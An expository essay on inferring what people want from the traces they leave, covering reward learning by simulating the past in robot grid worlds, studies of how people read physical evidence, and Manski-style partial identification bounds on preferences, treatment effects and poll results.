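Shah and colleagues built this reasoning into an algorithm called *Reward Learning by Simulating the Past*. The designer lists features of the state, such as the number of broken vases or whether Alice is standing on a carpet. The algorithm looks for the feature weights, θ, and the reward of a state is the weighted sum of its features. It assumes that Alice is a softmax chooser who has been acting for T steps.

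For any candidate weights, the algorithm can compute Alice's policy and then the probability of any history. Adding up the histories that end in the observed state gives

p(observed state | θ) = Σ p(start) · Π π(a | s, θ) · P(next | s, a)

where the sum runs over those histories and the product over the steps in each. The weights that make this probability largest are the ones under which the observed state would have been least surprising.

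Even a small world has too many possible histories to list, since five actions and 20 steps allow about 95 trillion sequences of actions. But many histories pass through the same states, so the algorithm computes the probability of each state after one step, uses those probabilities to compute the ones after two steps, and continues to the last step.

The method finds the best weights by starting with a guess and repeatedly improving it. For each history that ends in the observed state, it calculates how the weights should change to make that history more probable. It then averages these changes, counting each history in proportion to its probability given the observed state and the current guess, and moves the weights a small distance in the direction of the average.

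In a world without chance, the change to the weights from one history is the features Alice met along it minus the features she would be expected to meet from the same start under the current weights. Suppose the current guess is that Alice doesn't care about vases. She would then be expected to break the vase some of the time, but no history that ends with the vase intact contains a broken one, so the difference is negative and the weight on broken vases falls. The simulated Alice becomes more careful, and the next change is smaller. Because a softmax chooser always has some chance of an accident, the weight would keep falling, but Shah and colleagues add a prior that favours weights near zero. How strongly Alice seems to care therefore depends partly on that prior.

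### Results in five small worlds

Shah and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulated grid rooms. In each room, the robot's instructions left out something Alice cared about, and the algorithm added what it had inferred to those instructions. In the results below, the algorithm was given Alice's starting position.

| World | Observed state | Inferred reward | What the robot did |
|---|---|---|---|
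| Vase | Intact vase in the robot's way | Negative for broken vases, slightly positive for carpets | Went round the vase |
| Toy train | Train still running on its track | Negative for broken trains and vases, nothing for the train's position | Avoided the train and the vase |
| Apples | Two apples in a basket that began empty | Positive for apples in the basket, negative for apples on trees | Picked apples without instructions |
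| Batteries | One of two batteries gone, train running | Positive for a running train, negative for batteries | Put the other battery in the train |
| Far vase | Intact vase, far from Alice's route | Almost nothing for vases | Broke the vase |

They compared this robot with two cautious ones that tried to protect the observed state. One received a penalty for any departure from the observed features, and the other for making states unreachable. In the train world, the first cautious robot immediately broke the train to stop it from moving. Neither cautious robot picked any apples, and when the instructions didn't mention the train, neither would use up a battery to keep it running. But both avoided the distant vase, even though Alice's behaviour gave no evidence about it, because they protected everything by default.

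The carpet result was an accident of the layout, since the routes to Alice's door usually crossed carpets. The battery result is ambiguous in a deeper way. Alice may have put a battery in the train because she likes it to run or because she dislikes having batteries around. Shah and colleagues describe these preferences as nearly indistinguishable, and the algorithm put weight on both. The robot behaved well because both preferences favored the same action. Given a drawer of fresh batteries and a fully charged train, a robot optimizing only for a running train would leave the drawer alone, while one optimizing for fewer batteries would try to get rid of them.

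Shah and colleagues also tuned the balance between instructions and inferred reward for each method. The successes show that a suitable balance exists, but a robot in a real house would have to find it without knowing the true reward.

### Not knowing when or where the past began

A robot entering a house won't usually know what the house looked like when its owner moved in. Shah and colleagues therefore repeated the tests, treating every starting state as equally likely. The inferred dislike of broken vases became weaker, because in many of the possible histories Alice had no chance to break one. The weight on apples in the basket also fell, since some might have been there from the start, but the robot still picked more apples. The spurious liking for carpets almost disappeared.

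The robot now avoided the distant vase too. One of Alice's possible starting points was the robot's own destination, and her shortest route from there would have gone through the vase. Shah and colleagues present this as a case where uncertainty improves the result, and in that world it did. But the improvement depended on the robot considering journeys that Alice never made. If Alice hadn't cared about vases, she would have left the same scene, and the robot would still have inferred that she cared.

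The algorithm also needs to know how long Alice has been acting. If it assumes only a step or two, nearly any goal could explain what she did. If it assumes too long a period, it still learns what to avoid, because a vase that has survived longer is stronger evidence of care. But its estimates of what Alice actively wants get worse. Two apples in 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares about apples. The batteries are even harder to explain, because the only history that fits has her waiting until the 98th step to use one. At worst, the robot in these tests did about as well as it would have by following its instructions and ignoring Alice's past.

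### Preferences that leave no mark, and wants that people haven't met

Shah and colleagues point out that the world can satisfy a preference without any human effort. One of our strongest preferences is for the atmosphere to contain oxygen, but nobody put it there. Like the distant vase, the air would look the same whether or not people cared about it, so an algorithm that looks for the results of human effort would find no preference for oxygen.

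*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) gives an opposite example, in which Bob's room is messy because he is too busy to clean it. The mess reflects how he weighs tidiness against everything else he has to do, so it is hard to tell from the room how clean he would like it to be. The state of a shared room also reflects what several people want and how they interfere with one another, but the method assumes that a single person produced it.

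### Simulating backwards

Adding up histories step by step works only if the algorithm can list all the states. Lindner and colleagues wanted to apply the idea to simulated bodies whose positions and speeds vary continuously, so they sampled possible pasts instead.

The method simulates backwards from the observed state. One neural network proposes the action that probably came just before, another proposes the state in which that action was probably taken, and the process repeats. The method then simulates forwards from the earliest state it reached, using the policy implied by its current estimate of the reward. It compares the average features of the backward and forward paths and shifts the reward estimate towards those of the backward paths. If the current guess is that Alice wants the vase broken, the backward paths contain an intact vase and the forward paths a broken one, so the estimated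 reward for an intact vase goes up.

Lindner and colleagues replaced only part of the known transition law with learned models. They trained networks to simulate backwards in time but still used an accurate simulator to go forwards. When they tried learning the forward model as well, the rewards and policies worked inside the learned model but failed in the actual environment. They looked back only ten steps because errors in the backward model accumulate, and looking back 30 steps gave worse results.

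The method also needs a source of features. If it could learn its own, it might explain the observed state by rewarding only that exact state. Lindner and colleagues therefore trained a separate network, mostly on random movements, to represent each state as 30 numbers, and had the method learn only the weights on those numbers.

With hand-made features, the new method behaved as the exact algorithm had in all five small worlds. For the moving bodies, Lindner and colleagues trained an expert on the true reward, took one state from its performance, and inferred a reward from that. They also tried a much cruder method that ignores the past and rewards any state whose features resemble the observed one. The table gives average scores over three runs:

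| Task | Expert | Simulating the past | Resemblance only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 1,000 | 303 | 6 |
| Running forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 | 6,466 |
| Running backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 | 12,443 |
| Hopping, with a penalty for falls | 3,363 | 1,850 | 2,537 |

The cruder method had the higher average in three of the four tasks. The observed state includes speeds as well as positions, so a single frame of a running body shows which way it is going, and reconstructing its past adds little. In the pendulum task, where reconstruction did better, the standard error was 299, nearly as large as the score.

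Reconstruction was more useful for two unusual skills, balancing on one leg and jumping. From one state of a cheetah-like body balancing on its front leg, the method learned to balance fairly well, while rewarding resemblance to that state produced nothing similar. Jumping was harder, since one state from the middle of a jump led only to erratic hops, but 50 states led to a fairly close match. Lindner and colleagues suggest that one can't tell what kind of jump a body is making from seeing it in mid-air at high speed, whereas the low speeds of a balancing body rule out a flip.

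The learned rewards were less successful than the learned movements. When Lindner and colleagues trained new policies more thoroughly on the same rewards, the balancing body tended to fall over or flip forwards. This suggests that the rewards did not capture the original performer's goal, because pursuing that goal more effectively should have improved the performance.

### How people read physical traces

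People often make inferences of this kind. In *Social inferences from physical evidence via Bayesian event reconstruction*, Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger (2022) showed participants a plan of a small room with up to three doors, three possible goals in the corners, sometimes a few walls, and a pile of cookie crumbs that a visitor had left on one square. Participants judged which door the visitor had used and which corner the visitor was heading for.

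The researchers compared these judgements with a model much like Shah and colleagues' sum over histories:

p(crumbs | door, goal) = Σ p(crumbs | path) · p(path | door, goal)

The model sums over all paths. It assumes that visitors take efficient routes and are equally likely to drop the crumbs at any point along the way. A visitor who took a six-square path through the square where the crumbs were found is therefore twice as likely to have dropped them there as one who took a twelve-square path.

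Across 23 rooms, the average judgements of 40 participants correlated with the model at 0.94, where 1 is a perfect linear match. A statistical rule that used only the number of doors and the distances from the crumbs to the doors and goals reached 0.49, even though the researchers had fitted it to the participants' answers. In a further experiment, 160 participants also saw which doors or goals the visitor had chosen on nine earlier occasions. They combined these past choices with the crumbs much as the model did, with a correlation of 0.91.

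Another 40 people drew the path they thought the visitor had taken. The doors and goals in their drawings matched the first group's judgements with a correlation of 0.89. This supports the idea that people reach such judgements by reconstructing what happened. Judgements about whether two piles of crumbs came from one visitor or two were harder to predict, with a correlation of 0.76. Because there were only 15 rooms, the plausible range for that correlation was wide, from 0.43 to 0.91.

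The crumbs were not left by real visitors, so these correlations measure how closely people agree with a model, not how often either is right. They suggest that people and the models rely on similar assumptions about how others behave.

People also allow for causes unrelated to what anyone wanted. *Traces of Our Past*, a review by Jara-Ettinger and Schachner (2024), reports that people tend to take an orderly arrangement as a sign that someone has been there. This tendency disappears, or even reverses, when a natural force such as gravity could have produced the order. Likewise, the hallway timer should make someone who finds the light off less likely to take that as a sign that someone has been there.

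According to the same review, even young children can infer more than a person's goals. From a picture of a dresser with some drawers open and others closed, they can infer whether someone was searching or playing, and how well a searcher knew where to look.

The participants in the cookie experiments had more information than most people who walk into an empty room. They knew from the instructions that somebody had been there, was equally likely to have come in through any of the doors, and had gone straight to one of the three corners. If the visitor could have wandered around first, crumbs on almost any square would fit all three goals.

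## What bounds on preferences hold under weaker assumptions?

Most of the inferences so far give a single number because they rest on an exact assumption, such as a switch that always works or a visitor who walks straight to one of three corners. Observers usually know less. A neighbour might know that the switch rarely fails and that the timer seldom comes on, but not the exact rate of either. Charles Manski's method of partial identification can use such rough knowledge, but it gives an interval instead of a single number.

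### Giving the missing part every possible value

Manski developed the method in the late 1980s for surveys in which some people don't answer. A faulty hallway camera creates the same problem. Suppose it works on 80% of mornings, and the hallway is dark on 60% of those. The share of all mornings that are dark is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × (share dark when the camera fails)

We don't know how often the hallway is dark on the mornings the camera misses, but the share must lie between 0 and 1. Those two extremes imply that the hallway is dark on between 48% and 68% of all mornings. The interval is 20 points wide because the camera misses 20% of mornings. Ten more years of recording with the same camera wouldn't narrow it, but repairing the camera so that it misses fewer mornings would.

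Researchers usually assume that the missing cases resemble the recorded ones, which here gives exactly 60%. Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, points out that no data can refute such an assumption, because it concerns only cases nobody observed. It may still be false. For instance, if the camera fails during power cuts, the hallway is probably dark on most of the mornings it misses.

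Manski's advice to start with the data alone and then add assumptions one at a time grew out of this idea. Molinari (2019), in *Econometrics with Partial Identification*, stresses that researchers should choose assumptions because they are believable, even if the result is an interval rather than a single value. Molinari traces this attitude to Koopmans, who, with Olav Reiersøl, warned in 1950 against choosing a model because it makes something identifiable.

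### Bounds on what a treatment does

*Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects* (Manski, 1990) applied the method to causal questions. When someone takes a training course, we can observe whether they find work afterwards, but not whether they would have found it without the course. For people who didn't take the course, the outcome with training is missing.

Suppose half of a region's unemployed people live near a training centre and half live far away. The course is taken by 90% of those who live near and 10% of those who live far away, so half the people train overall. In both groups, 70% of those who train find work, and 50% of those who don't train do.

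If everyone had trained, the half who actually did would have contributed 35 percentage points to the share finding work (70% of one half). The other half could have contributed anything from 0 to 50 points, so between 35% and 85% would have found work. By the same reasoning, between 25% and 75% would have found work if nobody had trained. The effect of training everyone is therefore between −40 points (35 − 75) and +60 points (85 − 25). Without further assumptions, Manski's bounds for a yes-or-no outcome are always 100 points wide and always include zero, so we can never tell from the data alone whether a treatment helps or harms.

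| Assumption | Effect of training on the share who find work |
|---|---|
| None | −40 to +60 points |
| Training never costs anyone a job | 0 to +60 points |
| Distance affects only who trains | +8 to +28 points |
| Both of these | +16 to +28 points |

The distance row uses an exclusion restriction, which assumes that people near the centre and people far away would do equally well on average if they all trained, and equally well if none did. Nearly everyone near the centre trains, so the share who would find work with training must be between 63% and 73%. The range from people far away is 7% to 97%, but the same share must lie in both ranges, so the narrower one applies. The narrower range for the share who would find work without training comes from people far away, and is 45% to 55%. Training therefore raises the share who find work by 8 to 28 points. The lower limit rises to 16 points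 if we also assume that training never hurts. Near the centre, 68% found work even though some hadn't trained, so at least 68% would if everyone trained. Far away, 52% found work even though some had trained, so at most 52% would if no one did.

The exclusion restriction comes from Manski's 1990 paper, and the assumption that a treatment never hurts comes from later work. In *The ET Interview* (Tamer 2018), Manski said that the biostatistician James Robins had independently found the same bounds for experiments in which some participants don't follow their assigned treatment.

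### The hallway light

The training data at least show who took the course, whereas a record of the light doesn't show when the resident pressed the switch. As before, the mixture equation gives the resident's habit as

q = (0.6 − m0)/(m1 − m0)

With no assumptions about the switch or the timer, q can be anything from 0 to 1, because the timer alone may determine the outcome. Adding the natural assumption that pressing the switch makes darkness more likely, so that m1 is greater than m0, doesn't narrow this interval, because the effect may be tiny. A resident who presses on 90% of mornings fits the record if m1 is 0.61 and m0 is 0.51, and one who presses on 10% fits if m1 is 0.69 and m0 is 0.59.

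Now suppose a neighbour is sure that the switch works at least 80% of the time and that the timer darkens an untouched hallway on at most 30% of mornings. In symbols, m1 lies in [0.8, 1] and m0 in [0, 0.3]. The better the switch and the busier the timer, the fewer presses it takes to explain the record. The lowest possible q therefore combines a perfect switch with the busiest timer:

(0.6 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3) = 0.43

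The highest combines the worst switch with no timer:

(0.6 − 0)/(0.8 − 0) = 0.75

The resident presses on between 43% and 75% of mornings. Under softmax choice, the net value of switching is the log-odds of q, which runs from −0.29 to 1.10. This range includes zero, so the neighbour still can't tell whether switching is worth the resident's effort.

A stronger limit on the timer settles that question. If the timer darkens an untouched hallway on at most 10% of mornings, q is at least 0.5/0.9, or 0.56, and the net value is at least 0.22. If it does so on 20% of mornings (m0 = 0.2) and the switch is perfect, the resident presses on exactly half of mornings, which implies indifference. Anyone who believes m0 is below 0.2 can therefore conclude that switching is worthwhile without knowing the exact figure.

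The sign doesn't depend on softmax choice either. In the interview with Tamer, Manski discusses work from the 1980s that in effect assumes only that people choose the better of two options more than half the time. Under that assumption, a resident who presses on at least 56% of mornings must still prefer pressing, but the observer can no longer tell by how much.

The bounds on b, which measures how much the resident wants darkness, also depend on the effort of pressing. If pressing takes no effort, b is the log-odds of q divided by m1 − m0. With the neighbour's original limits, b then lies between −0.41 and 1.37, so the resident may like or dislike a dark hallway. With the stricter limit on the timer, b lies between 0.25 and 1.37, so the resident must like it. If the effort could be anywhere from zero to one unit, b would lie between −0.41 and 2.84 under the original limits. With no limit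 on the effort, b would have no upper limit.

### A second household with the same wiring

Suppose another flat in the building has the same switch and timer, and its hallway is dark on 90% of mornings. Whatever the household's habits, that share is a weighted average of m1 and m0, so at least one of them must be 0.9 or more. Since m0 is at most 0.3, m1 must be at least 0.9. The second household's record therefore shows that the switch is better than the neighbour could guarantee without it.

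The neighbour also learns more about the first household from this. The household's highest possible q falls from 0.75 to 0.6/0.9, or 0.67. The lower limit stays at 0.43 because it was already calculated for a perfect switch.

| What the observer assumes | How often the first resident presses (q) | Net value of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 to 1 | Anything |
| Pressing makes darkness more likely | 0 to 1 | Anything |
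| Switch works at least 80% of the time, timer at most 30% | 0.43 to 0.75 | −0.29 to 1.10 |
| The same, plus the second household | 0.43 to 0.67 | −0.29 to 0.69 |
| Switch at least 80%, timer at most 10% | 0.56 to 0.75 | 0.22 to 1.10 |
| The same, plus the second household | 0.56 to 0.67 | 0.22 to 0.69 |
| Switch always works, no timer | 0.6 | 0.41 |

Comparing the two households is easier than measuring either one. Subtracting one mixture equation from the other gives

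0.3 = (q₂ − q₁)(m1 − m0)

If pressing makes darkness more likely, the second bracket is positive, so the second resident must press more often. The observer can rank the two residents by how often they press without any numerical limits on the switch or timer. Because the effect of pressing can't exceed 1, their pressing rates must differ by at least 30 percentage points.

The assumption that pressing helps had no effect on its own, but combined with shared wiring it implies that the first resident presses on at most 67% of mornings and the second on at least 75%. Shared wiring alone would leave two possibilities for the second resident. Either pressing darkens the hallway and they press on at least 75% of mornings, or pressing lights it and they press on at most 25%. An identified set can therefore have a gap, in this case between 25% and 75%.

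The two residents' preferences differ more than their behaviour does. If pressing takes no effort and the neighbour's original limits hold, b is at most 0.77 for the first resident and at least 2.20 for the second, so the second values a dark hallway at least 2.8 times as much as the first. If the residents might differ in how much they mind pressing, the observer could rank their net values of switching but not their desire for darkness.

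The bounds on the gap in habits depend on how the observer calculates them. Under the original limits, the second resident presses on 86% to 100% of mornings and the first on 43% to 67%. Subtracting those intervals gives a gap of 19 to 57 percentage points, which is too wide because the extremes require different switches or timers in the two flats, and the shared wiring rules that out. Solving both equations together gives 30 to 50 points. Kline and Tamer (2022), in *Recent Developments in Partial Identification*, call an identified set *sharp* if every value in it is compatible with the data and assumptions. A set that is too wide is still valid, because it contains the truth if the assumptions hold, and it may be the best anyone can derive in a complicated model.

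This reasoning assumes that the flats have the same wiring. Suppose the first household has no timer and a switch that works only 80% of the time. Its resident then presses the switch on 75% of mornings, above the 67% limit from the comparison. If the second household just had a better switch, the observer's narrowed interval would exclude the true rate.

### Bounds on what bidders and workers want

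Most published bounds on preferences start from recorded choices, so researchers don't first have to infer what people did. Auctions are a well-known example. An exact model of an open auction has to specify how each bidder decides when to raise an offer. In 2003 Philip Haile and Elie Tamer made the much weaker assumptions that bidders never offer more than the item is worth to them and don't let someone else win at a price they would willingly beat.

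Suppose bids must rise by at least 5 dollars, one bidder stops at 40 and the auction ends at 90. The item is worth at least 40 to that bidder, because they bid that much, and no more than 95, because they would otherwise have bid again. It is worth at least 90 to the winner, but the bids set no upper limit. Over many auctions, such intervals limit the share of bidders who value an item above any given price. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, report that economists have used inequalities like these to bound both bidders' valuations and the most profitable minimum price for a seller. The method needs a record of every bidder's highest bid. A record of only the final owner would show that nobody else was willing to beat the price, but would set no lower limit on any particular loser's valuation.

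Manski regards Samuelson's work on revealed preference as an early example of partial identification. In *Identification of Preferences and Evaluation of Income Tax Policy* (2012), he uses the same reasoning to ask what people's working hours show about how they would respond to a new tax. He initially assumes only that people prefer more income and more free time.

Suppose someone earns 20 dollars an hour, can work 0, 20 or 40 hours a week, and chooses 20. A new tax takes a quarter of any weekly income above 400 dollars. Working 20 hours pays the same as before and working 40 hours pays less, so this person will still work 20. If the tax takes a quarter of all income instead, working 20 hours also pays less, and the earlier choice no longer rules out any of the three options. The person may work more to make up the loss, work the same hours or stop working.

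Manski then assumes that groups who face different taxes have the same mix of preferences, and limits the form those preferences can take. Both assumptions narrow the range of possible preferences, but in general they don't determine them. The observer in this study sees each person's working hours and knows which combinations of work and income were available.

### Bounds on rankings when only totals are available

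A record of totals loses information about individuals even if every total is exact. Sher, Fox and colleagues (2011) show in *Partial Identification of Heterogeneity in Preference Orderings Over Discrete Choices* that, with four or more options, knowing the share of people who choose each option from every possible menu is not enough to determine how many people hold each possible ranking.

Suppose two canteens serve dishes A, B, C and D, but not all of them every day. In both, all diners prefer A and B to C and D, half prefer A to B, and half prefer C to D. The diners who prefer A to B also prefer C to D in the first canteen, but prefer D to C in the second. Both canteens sell the same share of each dish on every possible menu. The share of diners with the ranking A, B, C, D is 50% in the first canteen and zero in the second, and sales records alone are consistent with any share in between.

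The number of unknowns grows faster than the data as dishes are added. Three dishes have six possible rankings, so describing a population takes five independent shares, and choices from the menus also provide five independent frequencies. With four dishes there are 24 rankings, so describing a population takes 23 independent shares, but the menus provide at most 17 independent frequencies.

For each ranking, Sher and colleagues' method uses linear programming to find the smallest and largest share of people who could hold it, given all the sales. Computers can do this easily when the number of options is small. The sales totals identify some features exactly, such as the share of people who rank a given dish third and how people would vote between any two or three menus. Following individual diners from one menu to the next could reveal the full distribution of rankings.

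### When people have no ranking

Everything so far assumes that people can rank their options. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2021), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, allow for people who can't. In their model, each option has a highest and a lowest utility for each person. Someone prefers one option to another only if its lowest utility is above the other's highest. If the two ranges overlap, the person may choose either option, and the model doesn't restrict how they choose.

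If people can choose without having a preference, a choice shows only that the person doesn't prefer the other option. In a contest between two candidates, the share of voters who prefer one of them can't be larger than that candidate's vote share, since anyone who prefers a candidate votes for that candidate. The share could be zero if none of the candidate's voters had a preference between the two.

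Comparing ballots that list the candidates in different orders can narrow the bounds. Suppose a candidate wins 55% of the vote where ballots list her first and 48% where they list her second, and voters' preferences are the same in both places. At most 48% of voters can prefer her, because the rest voted for her opponent where she was listed second. At most 45% can prefer her opponent, because the rest voted for her where she was listed first. So at least 7% can't have ranked the two.

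Beresteanu and Rigotti applied the method to two 2018 Ohio Supreme Court races, using results from Lorain County. Ohio varies the order of names across precincts, and the ballots didn't show the candidates' parties. They found that name order had a noticeable but small effect on the bounds. More than 20% of voters left these races blank. This adds a second source of doubt, because a voter who left a race blank may have had no ranking of the candidates, or may have had a preference and not expressed it.

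The researchers saw only each precinct's totals, not how anyone voted. But these are still totals of choices, because each valid vote adds exactly one to a candidate's count and nothing else adds to it. In the notation of the hallway example, m1 is 1 and m0 is 0. We can't infer choices from totals this way in a hallway with a timer of unknown reliability.

### Combining what people say with what they do

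Surveys can supply information that a record of behaviour lacks, but economists have often distrusted them because people don't always do what they say they would. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, use people's answers to sort them into types, and then look at how people of each type behave. The answers can be badly biased, as long as they reveal the hidden traits that affect both people's circumstances and their choices.

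Suppose half the older workers in a survey are "sensitive", meaning their answers change a lot when they imagine being in poor health, and the other half are "steady", meaning their answers don't. Of the workers actually in poor health, 80% are sensitive and 50% are out of work. A researcher wants to know what share of all workers would be out of work if everyone were in poor health.

If the survey and employment records can be linked, the researcher can check each type separately. Say that in poor health 55% of sensitive people and 30% of steady people are out of work. With equal numbers of each type, the answer is 42.5%. If the records can't be linked, the researcher knows only that

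0.5 = 0.8 × (sensitive rate) + 0.2 × (steady rate)

This is another mixture equation, but with known weights. If the steady rate can be anything from 0 to 1, the solution lies between 31% and 69%. Méango and colleagues derive the narrowest possible bounds for more detailed answers, where people give a probability instead of falling into one of two types.

Méango and colleagues applied the method to the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. In 2016 it asked some participants under 65 how likely they were to be working in two years if their health were good or poor. In 2018 it recorded their health and whether they were working. The answers implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Participants' actual behaviour suggested a smaller effect, which was larger for people aged 50 to 59 than for those closer to retirement.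 Estimates combining answers and behaviour were close to those from behaviour alone. The researchers conclude that, in this case, the gap between what people say they would do and what they do matters more than hidden differences between people in good and poor health.

The study treats being out of work as a choice, which is true of someone who retires early but not of someone whose employer closes down. As with the hallway light, an observer of the 2018 record sees the result and has to assume who caused it.

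### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Researchers complained about wide bounds long before Manski. William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey worked out similar bounds in 1954 while assessing Alfred Kinsey's research on sexual behaviour. According to the interview with Tamer, Cochran later called such bounds "distressingly wide" and didn't think them useful. Manski remembers seminar audiences in the 1990s objecting, "Nothing in, nothing out." Vazquez-Alvarez, Melenberg and van Soest describe Manski's approach as appealing, flexible and easy to apply, but say the bounds are often too wide.

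In *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error in Election Polls*, Dominitz and Manski (2024) reanalysed a *New York Times* and Siena College poll from the summer of 2024. Only about 1.4% of the voters the pollsters tried to reach took part. Among participants who chose Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump. The margins below combine sampling error with the largest error that missing voters could cause under each assumption.

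| Assumption about voters who didn't take part | Estimate for Trump | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| They have the same preferences as those who did | 54.4% | ±1.3 points |
| None | 50.1% | ±49.3 points |
| Between 30% and 70% of them prefer Trump | 50.1% | ±19.7 points |
| Their support for Trump is up to 10 points lower | 49.5% | ±5.1 points |

We learn almost nothing from the second row, and interviewing more people at the same response rate wouldn't change that. But the narrow margin in the first row comes almost entirely from an assumption about the 98.6% of voters who didn't take part. With the fairly modest change to that assumption in the last row, Trump's lead disappears, so the first row alone doesn't show how fragile the lead was.

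Manski replied to the seminar audiences that the widest bound is only the start. He said researchers should present results under a series of assumptions, from weakest to strongest, so that readers can stop at the last result they believe. Stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusions less believable, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. People who disagree about the stronger assumptions can still agree on the wider bounds.

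This answers the objection that the method is uninformative, but it doesn't narrow any particular interval. In the hallway, an observer needs numerical limits on the switch and timer to infer how often a single resident presses. Those limits can't come from the record of the light, but they could come from an electrician or a week of testing. If the observer guesses instead, the conclusion about whether switching is worthwhile depends on whether they choose a limit of 10% or 30%, and the calculation can't help them choose.

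Whether an interval is too wide also depends on the question. An interval of 0.43 to 0.75 is too wide to predict how often the resident will press next month or to tell whether switching is worthwhile. But we can rank the two residents without any numerical limits. In the training example, an official deciding whether to keep the course may only need to know that it has a benefit, and an interval of 8 to 28 points is enough to show that, though the size of the benefit remains uncertain.

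Narrow bounds can mislead more than wide ones. Suppose the timer darkens an untouched hallway on half of all mornings, so the resident presses on only 20%. The neighbour who was sure the timer's share was at most 30% would report an interval of 43% to 75%, which excludes the true figure. The neighbour could not detect this mistake from the hallway's record. Some wrong assumptions, however, conflict with the data. If the neighbour thought the timer worked on at least 70% of mornings and the switch on at least 80%, no pressing habit could leave the hallway dark on only 60% of them, and the identified set would be empty.

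## Can outcomes separate wants from beliefs, available options and mistakes?

Suppose an electrician has tested the whole hallway, so the observer knows exactly how the switch and the timer work. The observer can then tell from the share of dark mornings how often the resident presses the switch, but still may not be able to tell what the resident wants. The resident may be wrong about the timer, unable to reach the switch, or bad at getting what they want.

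### Acting on a false belief

Suppose a dark hallway is worth five units to the resident (b = 5) and pressing the switch takes one unit of effort (c = 1). The switch always works (m1 = 1). If the resident doesn't press it, the timer darkens the hallway on 10% of mornings. A resident who knows this gains 5 × (1 − 0.1) − 1 = 3.5 units on average by pressing, and under softmax choice presses on 97% of mornings. A resident who wrongly believes that the timer works on 90% of mornings expects to gain 5 × (1 − 0.9) − 1 = −0.5 units, and presses on 38%. If this resident leaves home before eight, they may never discover the mistake.

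The first hallway is dark on 97% of mornings and the second on 44%, although the residents want the same things. An observer who knows the wiring and the effort of pressing, and assumes that both residents know the wiring too, calculates that b is 5 for the first resident and 0.56 for the second. Because of this error, the observer also mispredicts what happens if someone removes the timer and tells the second resident, who will start pressing on 98% of mornings rather than the expected 39%.

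As in the earlier example of a resident who might be counting on the timer, we can use the pressing rate to calculate the product of how much the resident wants darkness and how much they think pressing helps, but not either factor alone. At a rate of 38%, that product is 0.5.

Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, finds the same problem in the ultimatum game, a well-known economic experiment. One player, the proposer, offers the other a share of a sum of money. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, which experimental economists have taken as evidence that people care about fairness. Manski imagines proposers who either care only about their own payoff or care equally about both players' payoffs, and who hold one of three beliefs about which offers the other player will accept. With 60 dollars to divide, they would make these offers:

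| Believed chance of acceptance | Cares only about own payoff | Cares equally about both |
|---|---|---|
| Rises from 50% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an even split | $15 | $30 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for an even split | $30 | $30 |
| Rises from 0% for an offer of nothing to 100% for the whole sum | $30 | $40 |

Four of the six types offer an even split. The selfish proposer in the top row offers 15 dollars because a 75% chance of keeping 45 is worth more on average than a certain 30. The selfish proposers in the other two rows expect low offers to fail more often, so they offer half even though they don't care about fairness. If these were the only six types, an offer of 15 or 40 dollars would reveal the proposer's preferences, but the common offer of 30 wouldn't.

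### Asking people what they expect

Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities. Manski finds this implausible because people have to learn those probabilities from limited evidence, as economists do. For example, labour economists disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so teenagers are unlikely to know.

A wrong assumption about expectations can hide a preference. Suppose college raises able students' earnings more than other students', but all students expect the average gain. A researcher who assumes that students take their own ability into account will find that those with the most to gain are no more likely to enrol, and may conclude that students don't care about earnings, when they do care but misjudge how much they would gain.

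Manski recommends asking people for their probabilities directly. Economists have done this in surveys since the early 1990s, asking people their chances of losing their job, becoming a victim of crime or dying. In the hallway, the observer could ask the second resident how often the timer works. Combining the answer, 90%, with the pressing rate and the effort of pressing gives the correct b of 5.

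The answers may not be enough to make predictions about a new situation, which may also require knowing what people would come to expect there. Some people may not have an exact probability in mind, so Manski suggests letting them give a range. In a later review, Manski urges economists to measure how people revise their expectations after unexpected shocks. He worries that theorists will otherwise keep producing models of expectations without evidence to test them against.

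### When the observer knows only a range of beliefs

If nobody has asked, the observer can still use bounds. In *More on random utility models with bounded ambiguity* (2018), Manski has the researcher specify a set of plausible beliefs instead of a single one. Let v be the amount by which the resident thinks pressing raises the chance of a dark hallway, and suppose v lies between v0 and v1. If the resident doesn't dislike darkness, then

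b·v0 − c ≤ log(q/(1−q)) ≤ b·v1 − c

For the resident who presses on 38% of mornings, with c = 1 and v between 0.1 and 0.9, b lies between 0.56 and 5. The upper limit disappears if v might be zero or negative, because even a very strong desire for darkness has little effect on someone who thinks pressing hardly helps. If c is also unknown, b could take any value. Manski proved more generally that researchers can't bound preferences unless they know, for at least some people, whether those people think an action will help or hurt.

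The resident may also think only that the timer works on between 10% and 90% of mornings. Manski assumes that such people avoid any option that is worse under every belief in their range. With two options, this gives the same bounds as when people have an exact belief that the researcher doesn't know.

### Inferring beliefs from behaviour

Computer scientists have tried to infer beliefs and wants together. Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, estimate the reward, the person's beliefs about the transition law, and the true transition law from records of states and actions. They look for the combination that makes the record most probable:

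p(record) = p(start) · Π π(a | s; reward, beliefs) · P(next | s, a)

The first factor in the product depends on what people want and believe, and the second only on how the world works. Because people choose actions partly for their expected results, their choices contain some information even about actions that nobody took. Estimating rewards and transition laws together gave more accurate estimates of both from limited data, in tests on an artificial world and on a task that required the method to transfer what it had learned.

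But maximising this probability can't separate wants from beliefs in the hallway, because every combination in which b times v is 0.5 makes a 38% pressing rate equally probable. The search would stop at whichever of these combinations it reached first, unless the researcher restricted the form of the reward or the beliefs.

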